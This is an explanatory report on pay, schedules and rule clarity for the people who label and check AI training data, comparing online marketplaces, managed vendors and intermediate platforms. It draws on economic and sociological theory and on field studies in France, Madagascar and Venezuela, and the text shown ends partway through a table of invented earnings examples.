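# Working conditions in AI data supply chains: how marketplaces and managed vendors differ in pay, schedules and rules

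## How AI developers obtain data work, and what workers need from the arrangement

Data work is the human labour of producing, labelling, checking or correcting the data that companies use to build and run AI systems. AI developers usually buy this work through a data supply chain, a sequence of firms and people, and seldom employ the workers themselves. The company at the top of the chain, called the lead firm, uses the data and sets the standards for it. At the other end, workers use a computer or phone to outline cars in photographs, read sentences into a microphone or decide which of two chatbot answers is better.

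### What data workers do

AI developers need this labour because many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. In supervised machine learning, an algorithm works through these examples, such as photographs tagged "dog" or "other", until it can tag new photographs itself. In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) interviewed French platform workers and a few of the companies that use them, and sorted what people do for AI into preparation, verification and impersonation.

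Data preparation includes both creating data and annotating it. Some workers recorded five ways of asking a virtual assistant about the weather, while others drew circles around tomatoes in pictures of salads. Clients paid more for more precise annotation, which at the time meant a cent or two to sort an image into a category, less than ten cents for a rectangle around an object, and a few dollars per image for an outline accurate to the pixel.

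Verification starts once a system is on the market. One woman spent six months listening to recordings a few seconds long and correcting mistakes in a virtual assistant's transcripts of them.

Impersonation means that people do some or all of the work that customers think software is doing. Sometimes this is deception. A former intern described a luxury-travel start-up whose "automated" recommendations came from workers in Madagascar. Impersonation can also be a stage in building the software. The founders of Julie Desk, a French scheduling assistant, answered every request by hand for eight months to learn which patterns to program.

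Chatbots have added new tasks to data work. People write or mark answers to sample prompts and rank competing answers, and the developer then retrains the model on those judgements (Privacy International, *Humans in the AI loop*). As models improve, the people judging their answers need more expertise. AFP (2025) found Outlier, a subsidiary of the data-work company Scale AI, advertising for experts in biology, Malay and computer coding in Spanish, at $30 to $50 an hour. Other current work requires little skill but asks people to hand over personal information. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a project that asked people to photograph and film their own identity documents, for $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil and $7 in India.

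### One batch on a marketplace

Suppose a developer has 10,000 street photographs and wants a box drawn around every pedestrian and cyclist. It can post the work on a marketplace, an online platform where clients offer tasks and self-employed workers take them one by one.

The best-documented marketplace is Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Kauffman (2026), who relied on it as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that it once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026 without giving a specific reason, while AI systems were taking over some of its simple tasks (TechRepublic, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, 2026). Other marketplaces, such as Microworkers, adopted variants of its design, so its rules still show how marketplaces work.

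Clients did not recruit workers in the ordinary sense, but split the batch into small tasks, wrote the instructions and set a price for each item. According to Amazon's description of the process for clients, workers looked through the list, read the description, reward and time limit, often previewed the task, and then accepted it or moved on. The time limit began when a worker accepted the task. If the client allowed 300 seconds, the example in Amazon's *HIT attributes* (a HIT, or "human intelligence task", was one posted item), a worker who had not finished after five minutes lost the task to someone else.

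The client also checked the work, and workers were paid only if it was approved, according to Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work*. The client could take up to 30 days, after which the platform approved the work automatically. Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) repeated this rule for the last tasks before the closure. Under Amazon's *ApproveAssignment*, approval triggered payment of the worker's reward and Amazon's fee from the client's account. Rejection left the worker unpaid and lowered their approval rating, which could shut them out of later tasks, as CloudResearch's *Rejecting Workers* warned clients.

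On a marketplace, clients owed workers nothing when there were no tasks, and workers had to search for the next task on their own time. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024) point out in *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* that clients may have to design the tasks, prepare the training material and pay for expensive quality control, and usually cannot send bad work back for correction.

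### The same batch at a managed vendor

The developer could instead contract with a managed vendor, a firm that recruits, trains and supervises workers and sells their work. People in the industry often call these firms business process outsourcing companies, or BPOs. Sama, which has offices in Kenya and Uganda, is among the most closely studied.

A managed vendor recruits its own workers and tracks their skills. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on working conditions, found that workers at Sama start on a training contract of no more than ten days and then move to a fixed-term contract that matches the length of their project. When Muldoon and colleagues visited Sama in 2023, they found detailed records of which kinds of annotation each worker could do, which allowed managers to staff a large project quickly.

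With a managed vendor, the client still writes the instructions, or at least the standard behind them, and the vendor passes them down to its teams. Vendors differ from marketplaces in how they handle cases the instructions don't cover. If a photograph shows a man pushing a bicycle, for example, workers may not know whether to label him a pedestrian or a cyclist. A quality checker at the vendor can ask the client, who can then amend the instructions for everyone. Checkers and monitoring software review the work before the vendor delivers it, and the client can return a whole batch for revision.

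The client pays the vendor, and the vendor pays the workers a wage. Workers therefore do not directly lose pay when a bounding box is rejected, but they can lose time. Workers at Sama told Fairwork that correcting tasks, meeting targets and attending meetings could fall outside their paid hours. Sama then changed its overtime policy to count these activities as working time.

The vendor bears the cost of a gap in orders while a worker's contract runs. But a contract matched to a project can end when the project does, and the worker then bears the cost. Muldoon and colleagues found that a large share of Sama's workers had been there for three to five years or more, yet according to Fairwork, as of October 2025 Sama gave no permanent contracts, even to people with several years of service. Sama invited Fairwork to do a first assessment in 2023, so it may not be typical of vendors that have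 never allowed one.

### Platforms in between

Many chains fall between marketplaces and managed vendors. An intermediate platform selects, trains and supervises workers for particular projects without employing them. In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) place such platforms on a continuum between marketplace and firm and call them "deep labour", because several layers of contractors often stand behind them. The paper describes a French worker who checked a voice assistant for an American company. A Chinese platform had taken the order, a Japanese website advertised the job, a Spanish subcontractor recruited the worker, and a contractor in Italy managed the daily work.

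If the street photographs went to an intermediate platform, the platform would choose the workers, train and test them, and monitor their output, much as a vendor does. It would typically pay them by the task, as independent contractors, and would owe them nothing when there was no work. Workers on these platforms are therefore subject to much of the control a vendor exercises but bear the same risk of having no paid work as they would on a marketplace, and they may already have spent unpaid hours qualifying.

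The risk of going without work grows as an online platform of this kind recruits more people. At Mindrift, for example, some contributors started right after joining and others had to wait until a project needed them, according to Pulitzer Center reporting. When the company celebrated its ten-thousandth community member, one worker concluded that there was "definitely not enough work" for that many people.

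Muldoon and colleagues use a more detailed classification with six types of organisation. The types differ by whether the workers are self-employed or employees, whether the organisation does only AI data work or other work too, and whether it is outside or inside the AI company.

| | Self-employed workers, online | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier, many services | Type A, generalist platform: Mechanical Turk, Microworkers | Type B, generalist BPO: back-office firms that also take data work |
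| Outside supplier, AI data only | Type C, AI data platform: Mighty AI, Hive AI | Type D, AI data BPO: Sama, CloudFactory |
| Inside the AI company | Type E, internal data platform: Microsoft's UHRS | Type F, internal data service: in-house annotators |

These categories are simplified, and real supply chains can combine them. Microsoft's Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) counts as internal because only Microsoft's staff and authorised partners can post tasks there. However, *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) explains that workers reach it through outside firms such as Clickworker, Appen and OneForma, which handle registration, payment and support. More workers in that study had used UHRS than any other platform.

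The grid is most useful for distinguishing whether a worker has an employment contract from whether the organisation specialises in AI, since people often confuse the two. A specialised platform can require long training and careful work without employing the workers.

### Who supplies the largest developers

Outsiders have had to piece together which of these organisations work for which developer. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva (2026) did this using press reports, trade union statements and company publications. The research was for SOMO, a Dutch research centre that studies multinational companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon appears to have the most, with 18, and Google and Microsoft have 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much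 of the work takes place in poorer countries.

AI developers buy data work from both BPO firms and platforms. Silva lists Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama as BPO firms, and Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI as platforms. Dias reports that Amazon's suppliers include Scale AI, Appen, OneForma and Toloka. Appen has worked for all five companies, although Google ended its contract in 2024. Microsoft reaches workers through Appen, Clickworker and OneForma on UHRS. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI in 2025.

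Researchers classify Appen differently. Silva counts it as a BPO firm, Dias calls it a platform, and Tubaro and colleagues describe it as a former self-service marketplace that increasingly sells managed projects. One supplier may well run several kinds of supply chain at once, so a company's name alone is not enough to tell how its workers get their tasks.

Silva's counts are minimums, and they measure the number of supplier relationships, not the volume of work. Eighteen suppliers could mean eighteen large contracts, or two large ones and sixteen pilots. Developers do not publish the volumes, so public sources cannot show which is true. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to name the annotation services behind their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on openness each year, found developers most opaque about training data, computing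 power, and the use and impact of their models after release.

The secrecy also affects workers. Privacy International cites an investigation by The Verge, which found that Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know Scale AI owned the platform and that their projects had names like "Crab Generation" and "Pillbox Bratwurst". Many workers must sign non-disclosure agreements before they start. Dias, who spent a year mapping these platforms, could study the work only by contacting workers directly and joining the groups where they help each other. Workers in Africa did tasks for a secret US military unit through Appen without knowing it.

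### What workers need from the arrangement

For someone who depends on this work, four outcomes matter most: the level of pay, its steadiness, workflow predictability and rule clarity.

The level of pay is harder to read than it looks. Marketplaces and many intermediate platforms pay a piece rate, a fixed sum per finished item, and the advertised sum leaves out the hours for which nobody pays. Effective hourly pay puts them back:

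**effective hourly pay = accepted payments ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)**

In an invented example, a marketplace worker spends five hours labeling 100 images at $0.40 each, an apparent rate of $8 an hour. The client rejects ten of the images, so the worker receives $36 and is not paid for the half hour spent on those ten. The worker also spends an hour and a half looking for tasks and an hour on an unpaid qualifying test. In total, the worker earns $36 for 7.5 hours, 3 of them unpaid, which comes to $4.80 an hour.

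The same formula applies at a vendor. A hypothetical employee who is paid $40 for an eight-hour day nominally earns $5 an hour, but she earns $4 an hour if she stays two more hours without pay to redo a returned batch.

Waiting time is hard to count when calculating effective pay. Privacy International reports that tasks appear in Appen's queue with no clear system, so workers have to keep watching the screen, and that a Remotasks worker in Kenya took to waking every few hours at night to check for jobs. Whether such time should count in full is debatable, since someone who glances at a queue while cooking dinner is in a different position from someone who dare not leave the desk. In the invented example, leaving out the hour and a half of searching raises effective pay from $4.80 to $6 an hour, so two estimates are comparable only if they treat waiting in the same way.

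Pay is steady when a worker's income changes little from one week or month to the next. A worker can have a good average income and still earn nothing for three weeks. Income can vary because the pay per task changes, as well as the number of tasks. Former Scale AI employees said that pay on Remotasks changed with the number of available annotators and the urgency of the order.

Workflow predictability is the extent to which workers can know in advance when work will come, how much there will be, and how long it will last. Steady pay often comes with predictable work, but not always. A vendor's employee may receive the same wage every month without knowing whether the project will continue after the current contract ends.

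Rule clarity is how well a worker can know what counts as acceptable work, how the client or platform judges it, and how to contest a judgement. Small questions can decide whether a worker gets paid. Trainees on labelling platforms were given conflicting instructions on whether a shirt reflected in a mirror counts as a shirt. One of the French workers who circled tomatoes could not see what the task was for, and not knowing the purpose makes it harder to guess how the client wants doubtful cases handled.

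Workers also need someone to appeal to when they dispute a judgement of their work. On Mechanical Turk, the client could reverse a rejection, so workers appealed to the same person who had refused to pay them. Workers at a vendor can appeal to a supervisor. On an intermediate platform, the client's name may be secret, and workers can ask only the platform's support staff.

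## Theories of why the form of the chain should matter

Two people may draw boxes around pedestrians in the same images, one as a vendor's employee and the other for a piece rate on a marketplace. Economists and sociologists have several theories of why buyers use one arrangement or the other, and some of these theories imply that working conditions should differ too. Most of the theories are about dealings between companies, though, so drawing conclusions about workers from them takes further reasoning.

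### The choice between market and firm

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. He noted that a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to, not because relative prices have changed. He argued that firms exist because using the market has a cost: buyers have to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces that series of contracts with a single one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions, within limits, in return for pay. A firm tends to grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or through another firm.

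Online platforms have lowered the costs that Coase had in mind. Wood, Graham and colleagues (2019) point out in *Networked but Commodified* that platforms give clients a cheap way to find workers and a standard way to contract with them and pay them, so even small firms find it worthwhile to buy small pieces of work from people in other countries. By Coase's reasoning, such work should move from firms to markets.

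Some work should stay in firms because the buyer cannot describe it fully in advance. The longer a contract runs, the harder it is to forecast what the buyer will want, so the contract states only the limits of what the supplier may have to do and the buyer fills in the details later. Coase thought this happens far more with labour than with goods. For example, a marketplace client has to decide beforehand how to label a man pushing a bicycle, while a vendor's client can wait until someone asks.

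If the theory is right, clients should send marketplaces the tasks they can specify completely, and send vendors the tasks whose rules change as the work goes on. A vendor's employee may therefore know less in advance about what counts as acceptable work, but she normally earns her wage while someone decides how to handle an unclear case.

The theory also does not imply that a firm pays steadily. Coase wrote that pay under the employment contract may be fixed or fluctuating, and he rejected the idea that a guaranteed income distinguishes a firm. If vendors do pay more steadily than marketplaces, something else has to explain it, such as labour law or a vendor's wish to keep the people it has trained.

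A data supply chain can also combine the two forms. A vendor directs its employee's work all day, but she still depends on a purchase that the developer may not repeat.

### Lasting ties between companies

Coase treats buyers and sellers on the market as more or less strangers, but sociologists have objected that people seldom trade that way. Wood and colleagues credit the most influential version of this objection to Mark Granovetter, who argued in 1985 that people prefer to learn about possible trading partners from sources they know and trust, so buying and selling tend to take place within personal networks. Sociologists call this embeddedness. They distinguish arm's-length ties, which are one-off exchanges between parties who share no history and expect no future dealings, from embedded ties, which are lasting relationships in which the parties share information, trust and risk.

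Uzzi (1996), in *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, studied how such ties work in New York's dress trade. He chose this trade partly because its contractors are numerous, easy to replace and cheap to set up, which should suit anonymous markets. He interviewed 43 chief executives and staff members at 23 firms, for 117 hours in all, and then tested his conclusions on data about the ties among all the city's "better dress" firms.

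The interviewees distinguished "market" relationships from "close" ones. Close relationships involved trust, detailed information and joint problem-solving, which reinforced each other. One executive said that a factory used to his firm's garments would notice when a pattern was going wrong, whereas a new factory would just keep sewing. In market relationships, dissatisfied customers often left without explanation, and contractors had to infer the reason. Marketplace workers are in a similar position when a client rejects a batch without explanation or never posts another one.

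The clearest example is a manufacturer that was moving all its production to Asia. It told its close contractors nine months ahead so that they could adapt, but told its arm's-length contractors nothing. Telling anyone was risky, because contractors who know that an account is ending have less reason to do good work. One contractor said he kept up the quality of his work in return for the notice. This is strong evidence that a lasting tie can make work more predictable, but the close contractors still lost the business.

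Lasting ties could also keep work coming for a while. Some manufacturers sent orders to contractors who needed the work to survive, even though other shops would have given a volume discount.

Uzzi found that firms organised in networks were more likely to survive than firms with arm's-length ties, but only up to a threshold, after which the benefit reversed. Uzzi (1997) explained that very embedded firms become vulnerable to outside shocks and may miss information from outside their network. This suggests that a data vendor that depends on one large developer would receive steady, well-explained orders for a long time, then suddenly lose nearly all its business. Researchers who visited such a vendor in a good year would get a misleadingly favourable picture.

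Embedded ties in the dress trade usually grew out of referrals or earlier acquaintance and rarely out of anonymous contacts, so marketplaces should seldom produce them. Platforms also have a reason to discourage such ties, since, as Wood and colleagues note, a client and a worker who trust each other can leave the platform and avoid its fees. Still, some online ties last. Wood and colleagues surveyed 656 online workers in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and found that their longest continuous spell with a single client averaged seven months. These workers used freelancing platforms, where jobs range from data entry to programming and can be much larger than a batch of images.

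### From companies to their workers

Uzzi's story of the nine months' notice is about contractors, whose sewing-machine operators may have learned of it the next day or not until the last day. The theory has to be extended to cover workers, and Tubaro and colleagues do this for data work in a short passage.

Tubaro and colleagues start from the definition of embeddedness in *Embeddedness as a multilevel problem* (Brailly, Favre and colleagues, 2016), which combines vertical ties between employers and workers with horizontal ties among peers. A vendor's employee has both. Her supervisor can pass on information from the client, and she can ask the person at the next desk how a checker judged a similar image. Both ties are weak on a marketplace. Tubaro and colleagues therefore conclude that embedded workers are probably better informed and can expect "a more predictable workflow, and clearer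 rules".

Tubaro and colleagues draw this expectation from theory and state it before they present any evidence. The definition comes from Brailly and colleagues, who studied a trade fair for television programmes in Eastern Europe and wanted to explain market performance by looking at companies and their members together. Tubaro and colleagues extended it to workers' schedules and rules themselves.

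The expectation is plausible, but it holds only if evidence confirms each of the following:

1. **The vendor has an embedded tie to the lead firm.** Tubaro and colleagues infer this from the trust that such arrangements require. A vendor could equally be one of several that bid for every batch.
2. **The tie carries information that workers need**, such as forecasts of orders or the reasons behind a standard. Two companies can trust each other with confidential data and still not discuss next month's volume.
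3. **The vendor's managers pass the information on.** They may prefer to keep quiet, because staff who hear that a project is ending may leave before it does.
4. **Colleagues can talk about the work.** Non-disclosure agreements, individual targets and rivalry over the next contract can all prevent this.
5. **Workers can use what they learn.** Someone who knows in March that a project ends in June can plan better, but she still has no work in July.
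6. **The form of the chain causes the difference**, and not the task, the country or the kind of person the vendor hires.

Uzzi's fieldwork supports the claim about information between companies, though only for one industry in one city. The other claims need evidence from data work itself, and one could be true while another is false. Colleagues in an office might make the rules much clearer even if nobody there knows whether the project will be renewed, so workflow predictability and rule clarity need separate tests.

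### Why the form may make little difference

Tubaro and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that vendors do much for workers, based on relational inequality theory, which the sociologists Donald Tomaskovic-Devey and Dustin Avent-Holt set out in a 2019 book. As Tubaro and colleagues apply it, people who work for a company from outside contribute to its profits but are in no position to claim a share of them. They work in competitive markets that push their pay down, and they bear the cost of meeting the company's standards. Two people with the same skills and experience can therefore earn quite different amounts depending on whether they work inside or outside the company.

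Tubaro and colleagues expect "low remunerations and poor working conditions for all data workers", whatever their legal status, because marketplace freelancers and vendor employees both work outside the company developing the AI. In their view, it makes little difference whether a developer uses a platform or a conventional firm, except that a platform lets it outsource to individuals.

Theories of global value chains, which explain how companies spread production over several countries, partly lead to the same conclusion. In the framework that Gary Gereffi and colleagues published in 2005, as Tubaro and colleagues summarise it, companies move work abroad because of efficiency and transaction costs, and poorer countries may in time progress to better stages of production. If that is right, a vendor that starts by drawing simple boxes should be able to move on to specialised work, and its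 pay should rise.

Critics of this hopeful view emphasise power. William Milberg and Deborah Winkler argue that lead firms in rich countries deliberately keep their suppliers weak. A few large buyers facing many suppliers can encourage competition and excess capacity, which hold down prices and pay. Benjamin Selwyn argues that wage gaps between countries come from exploitation by northern firms, not from lower productivity in the South. Tubaro and colleagues add that platforms' management systems can limit how much workers learn, so low productivity may result from low pay rather than cause it. Economists have measured employers' power over pay more directly, using experiments on marketplaces.

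Excess capacity would affect schedules as well as pay. A developer might keep three vendors under contract when two could do the work. It would gain a spare supplier and a better bargaining position, but one vendor's staff would always be short of work, however long their relationship with the developer.

The embeddedness and exclusion arguments are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Embeddedness is a reason to expect differences between groups of outside workers, while exclusion is a reason to expect a gap between outside workers and the lead firm's own staff. A vendor's employee could have much steadier pay than a freelancer while both earn far less than an annotator on the developer's payroll. Comparing vendors with marketplaces therefore cannot refute the exclusion argument. That would take a comparison with in-house annotators who do similar work. The stronger claim,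 that the form of the chain makes little difference, is easier to test, since a clear gap between vendors and marketplaces on the same task would count against it.

Tubaro and colleagues themselves take a position between the two. They conclude that exclusion hurts all data workers, but unevenly, with pay less volatile at firms in Madagascar than on platforms in Venezuela.

### Control, personal networks and legal protection

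The ties that embed workers in a supply chain can also be used to control them. *Disembedded or Deeply Embedded?* (Tubaro, 2021) extends the concept of embeddedness from friendship and kinship to ownership and control. When a platform only matches buyers and sellers, economic ties are thin and workers have to manage on their own. When the platform belongs to a chain of outsourcing companies, those ties surround workers, and this "deep embeddedness" brings "both stronger constraints and higher rewards".

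This suggests that intermediate platforms should pay better than marketplaces and supervise more closely. Their rules may not be clearer, though, because each contractor in the chain may add its own requirements, and a worker's question may have to pass through every contractor before it reaches someone who knows the answer. Earnings may also be unsteady, because a platform can pay well per hour but offer hours only occasionally.

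Tubaro's idea of deep embeddedness also provides a different explanation for better pay, which could simply be given in exchange for tighter control. In Uzzi's dress trade, the benefits of close ties came from trust. Checking whether pay rises with the length of the relationship or with the amount of supervision could help to separate the two explanations.

Wood and colleagues also distinguish two ways a person can be embedded, a distinction they trace to the social theorist Karl Polanyi. A person can be embedded in a network of people who trust each other, or in institutions, such as labour law, the welfare state and strong unions, that shield workers from competition in the labour market. Wood and colleagues call the second kind normative embeddedness. They call its loss commodification, the treatment of labour like any other good for sale.

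Platform workers can have strong social networks and still lack labour protection. Wood and colleagues drew on interviews with 125 workers in six countries and on their survey, in which 88 per cent of workers had heard about online work from friends and 30 per cent had passed work on to friends, relatives or people nearby within the previous week. Yet one major platform told clients that they could end any worker's contract without notice, and workers spent an average of 16 unpaid hours a week looking and applying for jobs. A Filipino worker said that on the platform "you're on your own", although most of the tasks were the same as in an outsourcing office, where national labour law applied.

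The number of competitors helps explain why friends were not enough. In April 2016 the largest platform in the countries studied listed about 1.8 million workers worldwide, of whom only about 200,000 had ever billed an hour or earned a dollar. Friends could help each other find work, but they could not increase the amount available. Relying on friends was also risky. One Kenyan transcriber shared a job with a friend and later found that the friend had told the client in writing that the transcriber was incapable.

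The distinction applies to vendors too, since working for one guarantees neither colleagues to ask nor legal protection. An employee in a busy office can ask colleagues and a supervisor for help, but if her contract ends with each project, the law may do little for her after the final day. Someone with a permanent contract who works alone at home has more legal protection but fewer people to ask. This suggests that information about tasks and rules should depend mostly on whom a worker can talk to, while steady pay, notice and a right of appeal should depend mostly on contracts and law.

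### Clients choose the form to suit the task

All these theories are hard to test because clients do not assign work at random. Tubaro and colleagues expect clients to use arm's-length ties when volume matters more than quality, or when demand peaks briefly. This should happen most with data preparation, especially the creation of new data. Verification and impersonation usually involve fewer items and higher standards, so clients should prefer embedded ties for them. Confidentiality also favors embedded ties, since companies that build proprietary AI are reluctant to show sensitive data to an anonymous crowd.

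A difference in conditions between marketplaces and vendors may therefore come from the tasks, a problem that researchers call selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that simple labelling brings workers $2 an hour and demanding labelling brings $5, whoever organises it. On the marketplace, simple tasks take up nine-tenths of the hours. At the vendor they take up two-tenths. The averages are then:

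- **marketplace:** 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $5 = **$2.30 an hour**
- **vendor:** 0.2 × $2 + 0.8 × $5 = **$4.40 an hour**

A survey would find that the vendor's workers earn almost twice as much, even though in this example the form of the chain has no effect on pay.

Selection can also hide a real effect. If clients send their most ambiguous tasks to vendors, as Coase's reasoning implies, vendor employees may complain about confusing rules more often than marketplace workers do, even though the same tasks might have been more confusing on a marketplace. Workers differ as well. A vendor that hires only graduates will have staff who could probably earn more than other workers anywhere, and a vendor in a capital city pays wages that reflect the local labour market.

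Researchers could make better comparisons by following one task that clients buy in both forms, workers who move from one form to the other, or a client that switches from a marketplace to a vendor for reasons unrelated to the task. An experiment that randomly assigned the same work to one form or the other would be best. A task that clients buy in both forms is probably a borderline case, so the results may not carry over to tasks that clients nearly always buy in one form. Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge that case studies like theirs are less suited than experiments to testing causes.

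Selection also limits how much a change of form could improve working conditions. If vendors offer steadier conditions because their clients need accuracy and discretion, moving cheap, uniform tasks to vendors might produce short contracts and strict quotas instead of the conditions researchers have seen at existing vendors.

### What each theory predicts

Coase and Uzzi did not write about data work, so their rows in the table apply their reasoning to it. "No clear prediction" means the theory is compatible with either result.

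| Theory | Pay | Workflow predictability | Rule clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market or firm (Coase) | No clear prediction; pay in a firm may be fixed or fluctuating | Longer engagements in firms, because buyers use firms for longer needs | Fuller written rules on marketplaces; more decided along the way in firms |
| Embedded ties between companies (Uzzi) | No clear prediction for workers | Steadier orders and more notice for the vendor; a severe break if one client dominates | Better feedback from client to vendor |
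| Embedded workers (Tubaro and colleagues) | No clear prediction for the level | Higher at vendors | Higher at vendors |
| Global value chains, hopeful view | Rises as suppliers move to better work | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Global value chains, critical view | Low, especially in poorer countries | Low wherever lead firms keep excess capacity | Lead firms impose the standards |
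| Exclusion from the lead firm (relational inequality) | Low in every outside form | Poor in every outside form | Workers bear the cost of standards they did not set |
| Deep embeddedness (*Disembedded or Deeply Embedded?*) | Higher than on marketplaces | No clear prediction | Stricter rules, not necessarily clearer ones |
| Networks and institutions (Wood and colleagues) | Steady only where law or contract protects it | Depends on law and contract | Better where workers can ask each other |
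| Selection by task | Gaps between forms shrink when the task is the same | Gaps shrink when the task is the same | Vendors may look worse because they get the harder cases |

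## Field studies in France, Madagascar and Venezuela

Tubaro and colleagues tested their theory through fieldwork between 2018 and 2022 in three countries where data work is organised differently. They studied home workers on a platform in France, office employees of vendors in Madagascar, and marketplace workers in Venezuela. Most earlier research had focused on Mechanical Turk and similar marketplaces, so it provided little evidence about how vendors compare with them.

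### How the researchers collected their evidence

The project began in France in 2018 and 2019, with 908 questionnaires from workers on one platform and 92 interviews with workers, technology companies and suppliers of data work. The researchers expected supply chains to follow languages, since voice recognition and translation need people who speak the relevant language. They found that many French companies were also buying data work in poorer, mostly French-speaking countries.

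That led the researchers to Madagascar, a former French colony where about a quarter of the population speaks French. They collected 294 questionnaires there, interviewed 215 people (180 of them workers), and observed work at four data companies in the capital, Antananarivo. For comparison, they also interviewed managers at three companies in Cairo.

The Spanish-language part of the project covered Spain and Latin America. Researchers collected 2,428 questionnaires from workers on two large international platforms and interviewed 58 of those workers at length. They concentrated on Venezuela because its economic crisis had pushed so many people onto these platforms. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues, 2024) draws on the same fieldwork, adds Brazil, and gives some details about pay that the three-country study leaves out.

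These methods miss some people. In Latin America the researchers posted the questionnaire as a paid task, so they reached people still working on the platforms but not those who had quit. In Madagascar they could observe only companies that let them in, and those may treat their staff better than the rest.

### France: working alone at home

The French workers used FouleFactory (later renamed Yappers), a Paris-based platform that accepts only residents of France. It started as a French version of Mechanical Turk and then moved towards managed projects. Workers recorded their voices, removed names from CVs and tagged objects in images.

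Most of the French workers worked from home, often without contact with other workers, clients or the platform's staff. Slightly over two-thirds did data work alongside another job, or on and off between seasonal or temporary jobs. Few did it full-time, because the pay was too low and volatile to live on in France. Spanish workers were in a similar position, although a few more of them worked full-time on platforms while between jobs.

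French workers also had little interest in learning more about the work or sharing what they knew. Casilli and colleagues found that they were the most isolated of the four nationalities and the least likely to use online groups to help each other. This makes sense for people who earn a little extra money in the evenings, since time spent in a forum may not be worth the lost earnings. But a worker who does not understand an instruction may have nobody to ask.

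The money mattered to these workers. Casilli and colleagues report that more than one in five lived below the poverty line. Most were women, often with children. Women whose part-time jobs paid too little needed more data work, but childcare left them less time to search for the best tasks. On a platform that pays by the piece, people who can spend more unpaid time searching can earn more per task, so the same rules can produce quite different incomes.

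Tubaro and colleagues do not report a comparison of pay and schedules before and after FouleFactory changed its model. Such a comparison could have been a very good test of the model's effect, because the country and the platform stayed the same.

### Madagascar: contracts, offices and late pay

Few people in Madagascar do data work at home, because internet connections are expensive. Instead, small and medium-sized companies hire staff to fill orders, mainly from France. These companies belong to an industry that has run call centres and done data entry for foreign clients since the 1990s, and that now also offers data work.

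The companies' workers have much of what the French home workers lack. They have employment contracts, computers, an internet connection, and daily contact with colleagues, managers and sometimes clients. The companies train them and check their work. Projects can last up to a few years, and vendors have at least a little bargaining power because they negotiate large deals. Tubaro and colleagues conclude that pay is relatively stable as a result, and comparable to pay for other jobs in the local outsourcing industry.

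The field studies also found that many vendors were short of money and that their staff had heavy workloads in crowded suburban offices. Contracts were often short because foreign demand fluctuated. Vendors often paid late, and wages did not keep up with inflation.

In 2023, members of the research team wrote in The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions* that questionnaire respondents with formal jobs were generally permanent staff. This is hard to reconcile with contracts that are "often short-term". The questionnaire and the interviews may have reached different workers, or the law may protect even permanent staff so weakly that permanent status means little. The researchers stress that Malagasy employment law offers minimal protection and that unions are weak. The study does not establish how long a typical job lasts.

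Most of these workers earned between €96 and €126 a month. Team supervisors, who were usually Malagasy too, earned eight to ten times as much. At 40 hours a week, which may be an underestimate given the workloads, ordinary workers earned roughly €0.55 to €0.73 an hour, so pay at a vendor can be steadier but still low.

According to The Conversation, French clients manage the outsourced staff almost directly and install middle managers who look after the clients' interests. These managers can probably settle a question about a doubtful image faster than a marketplace client, who may never reply, but they may well also control the work more tightly. Because foreigners hold most of these posts, local workers can seldom get promoted. Casilli and colleagues describe this arrangement as a "quasi-employee" relationship, in which the French company controls the work without taking on an employer's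 obligations under French law.

Some Malagasy data work happens outside formal companies. Workers with a good reputation on international marketplaces accept tasks and share them among relatives and friends, in living rooms or cybercafés, without officially employing anyone. Formal companies also subcontract to informal ones, and The Conversation reports that the industry uses informal companies when it is short of staff. Part of the stability in formal companies may therefore depend on informal workers who are called in only when there is too much to do. Casilli and colleagues report wide pay gaps between formal and informal workers. Because both groups live in the same country, this is some of the better evidence that formal employment itself affects pay, although the groups may also differ in skills and tasks.

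### Whether the performance bonus makes vendor pay unsteady

Casilli and colleagues report that performance bonuses make up around half of a Malagasy worker's pay, and that this makes income volatile. They also credit the companies' employment contracts with reducing volatility. Pay can be less steady than a fixed salary and still much steadier than income from a marketplace.

The researchers did not publish month-by-month earnings for Madagascar, so nobody can directly measure how much workers' earnings varied there. *Data Work in Egypt* provides such figures for marketplace workers, from a 2024 survey of workers on Microworkers and Clickworker with 639 complete responses. It measures volatility over three months as the standard deviation of a person's monthly earnings divided by their average, counting a month without earnings as zero. Earnings count as very stable below 10 per cent and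 extremely volatile above 100 per cent. The extremely volatile group was the largest.

The same measure can show how much difference a bonus could make. The workers in this table are invented, but full pay of €110 a month, half of it bonus, is in the middle of the Malagasy range.

| Invented worker | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor employee who earns the full bonus every month | €110 | €110 | €110 | 0% |
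| Vendor employee who loses the whole bonus once | €55 | €110 | €110 | 28% |
| Vendor employee who loses the whole bonus twice | €55 | €55 | €110 | 35% |
| Vendor employee whose contract ends after two months | €110 | €110 | €0 | 71% |
| Vendor employee whose first month's pay arrives a month late | €0 | €220 | €110 | 82% |
| Marketplace worker who finds work in one month out of three | €0 | €0 | €60 | 141% |

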